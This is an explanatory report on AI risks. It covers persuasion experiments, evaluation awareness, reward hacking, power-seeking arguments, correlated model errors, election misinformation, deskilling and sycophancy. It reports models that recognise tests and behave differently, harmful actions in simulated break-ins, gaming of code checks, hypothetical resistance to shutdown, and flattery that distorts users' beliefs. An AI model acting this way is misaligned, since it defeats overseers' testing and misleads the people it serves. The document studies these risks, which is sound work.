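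In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, though it used models from mid-2025. If expert judgement is what's missing, a model that understands biology more deeply would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that only knows more facts.

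### Manipulation

In one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part and rated their agreement with the positions from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive set-up moved participants by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had started out opposed.

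The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. About 81% were accurate overall, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up. The most persuasive instruction, to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%.

Tailoring the arguments to personal information about the listener added less than one point, while additional training for persuasion made a much larger difference. This is evidence against the fear that AI will win people over through deep insight into each of them. It is fairly weak evidence about an assistant that someone has used for years, because the models in the experiment had little information about each participant and only one conversation in which to use it.

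Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true. The purpose, instructions and accuracy all differed from those in the British study. A model with a better grasp of the facts could persuade people without inventing facts, but developers would have to reward it for accuracy as well as for changing minds.

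### Goals that nobody intended

Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. A model that earns rewards when its code passes a set of checks may learn to write good code or just to get past the checks. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases until it meets a task where bad code can pass.

The greater fear is that such a system, when pursuing long-term plans, would seek power or resist people who try to stop it. It could do this without hating humans, because whatever its goal, it would usually have a better chance of success if it kept running, had more resources and faced less interference. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument is conditional, and that not every capable AI must behave this way.

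Deeper understanding is most dangerous on this route, because a system that understood people well could foresee their objections and plan around them. There is little sign of such planning so far. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four break-ins, and no attempts to conceal evidence. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, but none seemed to be part of a broader plan. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents.

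### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It is understanding applied to the model's own situation. A system that can infer from a box on the counter that the user takes warfarin could use the same skill to infer from an oddly impossible task that it is in an experiment.

The latest models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced such awareness in about half of its samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against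 its alignment.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those and at rate *r*₂ in the others, so testers observe

*r* = *a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₂

If a model treats real work like the tests it doesn't recognise, its rate of misbehaviour after release will be *r*₂, the rate in those unrecognised tests. Testers might observe misbehaviour in 1% of all runs from a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If that model recognises 43% of tests (*a* = 43%), *r*₂ is about 1.8%. If it recognises 99%, *r*₂ is 100%, so the same test result can come from a model that misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test.

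Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the simulated break-ins, the models acted harmfully when they thought nothing was real. Testers therefore need to know the direction and size of the effect as well as how often awareness occurs, and cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI partly checked for the effect by leaving out all the coding tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

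### How likely is extreme harm?

A serious break-in is far from a threat to humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that claims of extinction risk need their own justification, because people live in many places, can intervene and can recover from terrible disasters. Each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe needs separate evidence. They also count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential outcome, even if everyone survives.

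Joe Carlsmith put numbers on such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, it becomes possible to build powerful AI that plans (65%), that there are strong incentives to build it (80%), that safe versions are much harder to make than attractive but unsafe ones (40%), that some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this ends in humanity's permanent disempowerment (40%), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so

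0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate is very sensitive to its two 40% figures. Doubling both would raise it to about 20%, and halving both would lower it to little more than 1%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is far greater. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current training methods can't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend, and that a system much more intelligent than people would defeat any attempt to stop it. Yann LeCun agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but he concludes that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, and that engineers can build in objectives and guardrails.

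Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the first premise more than the second. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that power over the world depends on much more than intelligence, and that organisations will adopt AI slowly enough to keep control of it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability given for extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, but answers varied widely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks from the most advanced systems.

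The two camps also disagree about whether there would be a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one. The break-ins partly support this view, because the models left plenty of evidence and developers have since changed their training. But one of the four happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that understood its situation well enough to behave well, including in minor jobs, until nobody could stop it.

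## What makes deployment pervasive, and what that changes

A system in a minor job can still do serious damage if it has the same job in a great many places. Pervasiveness has five features that researchers can measure separately:

- Reach is how many people use the technology, and how often.
- Integration is how many other products and organisations run on it, often without their users knowing.
- Authority to act is what it can do before anyone approves.
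- Dependence is what people would lose if it stopped working tomorrow.
- Concentration is how much of the use goes through a few suppliers.

A technology's reach and its authority can differ widely. Pocket calculators have enormous reach and no authority. A bank's fraud-detection program may be used by only a few dozen employees, but it can freeze a customer's card in under a second.

### The five features in 2026

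Reach is the easiest to measure. At the start of December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion monthly users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The weekly and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, and adding them would count many people twice.

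OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard studied what people do with ChatGPT, using 1.5 million conversations up to July 2025. Tech Digest reported that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year, and that together with practical guidance and writing it made up 77%. At this scale even a rare use involves a lot of people. Only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or similar social and emotional matters, but with users sending about 18 billion messages a week, that was roughly 340 million messages weekly.

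The best public measure of integration is probably the traffic through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts this at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, up 40% in three months. Token counts are an imperfect measure, since one agent rereading a long file can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. People also encounter AI without choosing to, and about 60% of Americans say they read AI-generated summaries in search results, according to a survey cited in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

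Figures on authority to act are scarcer, and the most useful ones come from Anthropic. Its September 2025 Economic Index found that businesses handed over the task in 77% of their API use, compared with about half of conversations in its chat app. Its February 2026 study of Claude Code, its programming agent, found that new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have replaced approving every step with watching and stepping in. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, so the same pattern may not hold in a hospital or a bank.

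Dependence is the hardest to measure, because the direct way is to take the technology away. This happened in Italy in the spring of 2023, when the data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. Their later analysis, which covered many more programmers, found much smaller effects. Experienced users did somewhat worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly did better.

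People use AI far more now, so the Italian results are a poor guide to what a ban would do today. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, as de la Fuente and colleagues note. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of men who used AI at work at least occasionally rose from 48% to 61% between April and November 2025, and the share of women from 34% to 49%. There is a subtler sign in Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26% in under three years, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected grew from 17% to 32%. People complain like this about things they have come to count on. (The forum's users are younger and more often male than the public.)

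ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia published in Fortune (2026). Competition regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed 4,991 points to this index in January 2025 and 2,687 a year later. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the market had become much less concentrated but was still well above the threshold. App shares can also understate concentration, because separate apps can rely on the same supplier's models, as Microsoft's Copilot has largely relied on OpenAI's.

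### A hundred institutions and one mistake

Suppose 100 hospitals use software to check prescriptions, and a new drug comes onto the market. Each hospital's software has a 5% chance of getting a particular interaction wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more hospitals get it wrong is

*P*(*X* ≥ 20) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(100 − *k*), summed from *k* = 20 to 100

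where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals out of 100. This comes to about one in 9.5 million. If all the hospitals use one model, and it gives them all the same answer, either none of them is wrong or all of them are. The chance that 20 or more are wrong is then simply 5%, or one in 20.

| | 100 independent systems | Ten models, ten hospitals each | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
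| Average number wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that 20 or more are wrong | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 12 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that 50 or more are wrong | practically zero | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

The average error rate is the same in every column, so measuring it alone would not show why the number of models matters. Using ten models, as in the middle column, prevents all the hospitals from failing at once, but it makes a failure of 20 hospitals more likely than using one model does, because any two of the ten can cause it.

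The same average number of errors can cause different average amounts of harm, because a mistake often does more harm when others happen at the same time. One hospital that poisons some patients can send them to its neighbours, but 100 hospitals that do so in the same week have nowhere to send them. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that are wrong, the average harm is about 17 times as high when all the hospitals use one model as when they use independent systems.

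One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can correct a mistake everywhere as soon as somebody finds it. With 100 separate systems, somebody has to find and fix each system's mistakes.

Real systems fall somewhere between the columns. If the errors of any two hospitals have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number that are wrong is

√[100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 99ρ)]

The spread is about 2.2 for independent errors and 21.8 for identical ones. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 7.2, so models don't have to be copies of one another for the spread to get much wider.

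*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

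Some of this agreement is probably harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Benchmark answer keys also contain mistakes, and two excellent models will both "fail" a question with a wrong key by giving the same correct answer, which would make the best models look more alike than they are. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the correlation ρ in the formula. But it is still good evidence that buying from several suppliers isn't enough to give a hospital group anything close to independent errors.

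Different models can also share a mistake because they read the same web page. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. Many of the errors came from websites that were wrong and seemed to have been written with the help of AI.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

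In October 2026, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, NPR reported. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. The two percentages measure different things, so their product, 2.9% of adults or nearly eight million people, is not a reliable estimate of how many people chatbots misled about how to vote.

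That number is meaningless, mainly because the 14% concerns such things as deadlines and identification, while the 21% concerns candidates and issues. Labow gives figures that match the test better: 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10% how to register. Both include people who only planned to, some of whom presumably never did. Survey wording also matters a lot, since Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

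The 14% figure also gives every chatbot equal weight, though their error rates differed widely. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten and Claude one time in three. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit said the web version gave comparable results. De la Fuente and colleagues, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, had found a similar spread in June. In their test of six chatbots, 29% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but the rate was 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Weighting those two by their shares of the app market gives about 13%, less than half the unweighted 29%. The 13% is rough because app users aren't the same group as voters with questions.

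The share of people who get a wrong answer can also be higher than the 14% of answers that are wrong. Someone who asks five questions, each with an independent 14% chance of a wrong answer, has a 53% chance of getting at least one. But a wrong answer won't necessarily stop someone from voting. A voter who hears that the deadline is a week earlier than it is will just act early. De la Fuente and colleagues judged that 29% of answers had some flaw, but only 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. Other voters will check an official website, although the States United Democracy Center found that chatbots pointed people to one less than half the time.

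Error rates depend heavily on what the testers ask. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give. They also asked each question only once, though the same chatbot can answer differently the next time.

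To learn how many people AI misled, researchers would have to follow actual voters, see what they asked and what answers they got, and find out whether the answers changed what they did.

Even a good estimate of the total would leave out how the errors were distributed, which may matter more in an election. Wrong answers would mostly cancel out if they were spread evenly over the country and both parties, but they aren't. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones, and every chatbot did worse in Spanish. A county clerk who gives out a wrong deadline misleads the people who phone that office, while a popular chatbot that relies on an outdated page could give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks about that county. In a close local race, this might be enough to change the winner.

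### Losing influence without a takeover

None of these failures requires an AI with goals of its own, and neither does a much larger danger that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of ordinary decisions, with no sudden catastrophe. Spelled out, the argument is:

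1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people's work.
2. AI will become able to do most of that work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use AI instead of people, even if many of those in charge would prefer not to.
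4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will find it harder to steer them.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, people whose work has lost its value will have less money and less political weight, so they will struggle to get laws that would protect them.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

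The claim that institutions serve the people they need has some support from history. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and political scientists have linked oil wealth to longer-lasting dictatorships, though the size of the effect is disputed. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and the money hasn't made its government ignore its citizens. Retired people are also a counterexample, because states don't need their labour but still spend a great deal on them, in large part because they vote.

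These examples suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people as soldiers, police officers, judges and nurses. A vote counts only if officials carry out the result, and in the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI would do the officials' jobs too. No country has been in that situation, so we can't tell from history whether rights would survive it.

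The claim about competition is probably the easiest step in the argument to defeat, since laws can reserve jobs for people. A country that requires human jurors keeps them even if software is cheaper. But such a rule may put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have one, so the argument is stronger for armies and exporters than for courts.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* disputes both how fast this could happen and what people would be doing in the meantime. It distinguishes between inventing methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Only the methods can improve at the speed of AI research. The paper's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades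 later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI systems. It predicts even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in one large hospital system. The paper favors governments investing in resilience, the capacity to absorb failures and recover, over trying to stop dangerous AI from existing.

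The sepsis example is less reassuring than it might seem. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the same model by the time outside researchers published those results in 2021, and most of its users didn't know about its fault.

Adoption has been very fast. OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, three years and eight months after it launched ChatGPT. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) compares this with six years for Facebook, which is right counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Facebook took more than eight years from its actual launch in 2004. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, however, and 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic.

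This isn't a very good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mainly about organisations, because a person with a phone can start using ChatGPT in a minute without rebuilding anything. The NORC figures are a better test, and a rise of 13 to 15 percentage points in seven months is hard to describe as slow. But they include people who use AI at work only occasionally, which doesn't require an office to reorganise. Google's API traffic, which comes from software that companies have built, would nearly quadruple in a year if it kept growing by 40% a quarter. The steps from method to product and from product to first use now seem to take much less time than they did for electricity. It is much less clear from these numbers whether reorganisation is also faster.

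Dai and colleagues say ChatGPT has become "domesticated", a routine tool that people no longer notice much. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would Kulveit and colleagues, who worry mainly that each step of deployment will seem too ordinary to resist.

The public doesn't seem resigned so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and large majorities of both parties wanted the government to make human control of it a priority, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. If voters keep wanting human control and governments keep failing to provide it, that would be some evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, although governments often failed to do what voters wanted long before AI.

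Slow adoption would not refute them, because their argument does not depend on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also requires people to keep real control in the jobs where they direct and check AI systems. The Claude Code study fits this fairly well, since experienced programmers gave the agent more freedom but also stepped in more. But those programmers could still write the code themselves. A hospital that switches off its prescription software can keep working if it has enough pharmacists to check prescriptions by hand. If it let them go ten years earlier to save money, the people in charge would still have the authority to switch the software off, but the hospital could not keep working without it.

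## Effects on the people who use AI every day

A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions could lose the ability to check them by hand even if it keeps all its pharmacists, because people get worse at things they stop doing. The AI might also catch mistakes that the pharmacists used to miss, and that gain could be larger than the loss.

### Skill and learning

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully when the software is off.

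Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that started using such software in late 2021. Their 2025 study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

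The study compared results from before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against blaming AI alone. The centres' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have missed more.

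The strongest contrary evidence comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their starting rate. The study doesn't rule out skill loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

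The evidence for the benefits is stronger because it comes from randomised trials. In one reported by Sánchez, detection software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. If a hospital gained 14.4 percentage points in colonoscopies with AI and lost 6 points in those without it, it would still find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 30% of procedures. The two figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that skill loss matters most where the software is often unavailable. A more accurate detector wouldn't necessarily reduce skill loss, because doctors would have even more reason to wait for its marks.

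Students may never build the skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised with their usual materials, with plain GPT-4, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not the answer. They then took a test without help.

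KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. The tutor design largely removed the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning.

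GPT-4, now long out of date, got only about half of these problems right. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but users would also have more reason to copy its answers. The harm therefore probably depends more on whether the system gives users the answer than on how capable it is.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points. Across 14 other studies, they calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle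 of a class to about the 58th percentile.

Part of the explanation is how the students used the chatbot. Most asked it to explain things. The 9% of AI users who only had it do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but their advantage had vanished when they wrote without AI a week later. However, this 9% was only about seven students, and they had chosen how to use AI. Better evidence comes from six experiments that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards particular ways of using the same tool. Steering them towards explanations or hints raised later test scores in four of the six, including the Turkish trial.

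Time may also matter, since most of Contractor and Reyes's students used the full 35 minutes, whereas a pupil at home can stop as soon as the homework is done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, found that pupils studied less and learned less after ChatGPT appeared.

AI tutoring may also help pupils who would otherwise have no tutor. In the LearnLM Team's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at five British schools got help by text chat. Those tutored by a Google model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those tutored by humans. But a human tutor checked every message the model drafted, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if pupils used the model unsupervised.

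### Emotional reliance

A chatbot is available at any hour, and users don't have to support it in return. It could comfort a lonely person or replace company they would otherwise have looked for. Lonely people may also use chatbots more to begin with, so comparing how lonely heavy and light users are doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the difference.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tried to separate these possibilities in a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers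 accounted for differences between participants at the start.

The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this is still a correlation. The conditions they did assign made very little difference. For example, people assigned personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people assigned free conversation, but also slightly less dependent. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but because everyone had a chatbot, nobody can tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

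A larger trial varied how hard the chatbot tried to be a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. They found a direction **v** in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, and changed the activity **h** to

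**h** + λ**v**

A positive λ made the model warmer and a negative one made it more distant. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out more than a tiny benefit.

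Llama-3.1-70B is much weaker than current models, but the effect here depends on a choice developers make. Attachment peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about 0.3. A developer could make a more capable model less friendly.

In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days between May and July 2026. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Mood and hours worked did not clearly change.

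Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so emotional attachment can't easily explain the result. A likelier reason is that they had to ask other people instead. Some described getting recipes from their family or working through ideas with colleagues. The effect didn't depend on how much time people normally spent on AI each day, which doesn't fit well with the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial. But people who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping.

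The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who relied on it most. But unlike the other trials, this one tested the assistants people were using in mid-2026.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, to playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, but it is evidence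 against large harm to ordinary users. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least in the short term. These studies provide little evidence about people in a mental health crisis, who might react very differently.

### Judgement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If the bus driver with high blood pressure asked a sycophantic adviser whether to request a higher dose, it would probably tell her the idea was responsible, and she would go on skipping her tablets. Training on people's preferences can encourage sycophancy.

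Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version made people about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also rated its answers more highly.

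In a related experiment with invented conflicts, the effect was the same whether people were told the reply came from a person or an AI, so labelling AI advice probably wouldn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests that the effect occurs partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised. In the invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with a crowd that had judged the user to be in the wrong, so some of the gap may have come from that reply lowering people's confidence rather than from flattery raising it.

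*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found weaker effects. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. It slightly lowered their satisfaction with real social contact, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, though they spent as much time with others as before.

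Cheng and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o period, so their 49% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The effect of a given amount of flattery on people should depend much less on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues produced sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots just by changing the instructions, so developers can adjust the amount of flattery fairly easily. But when 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so a company that reduced flattery might lose users.

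Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values.

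The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot agreed with users that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Moderate or severe risk of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked the chatbot to write romantic messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

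The researchers counted actual harm separately from the potential for harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. One sign that users had acted against their values was regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The AI classifier that rated the conversations could also have misread some, though at least 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

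The study counted conversations rather than people, so we can't tell from it what share of users had their judgement weakened. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. In separate data from users who had rated their conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Users gave the conversations in these cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

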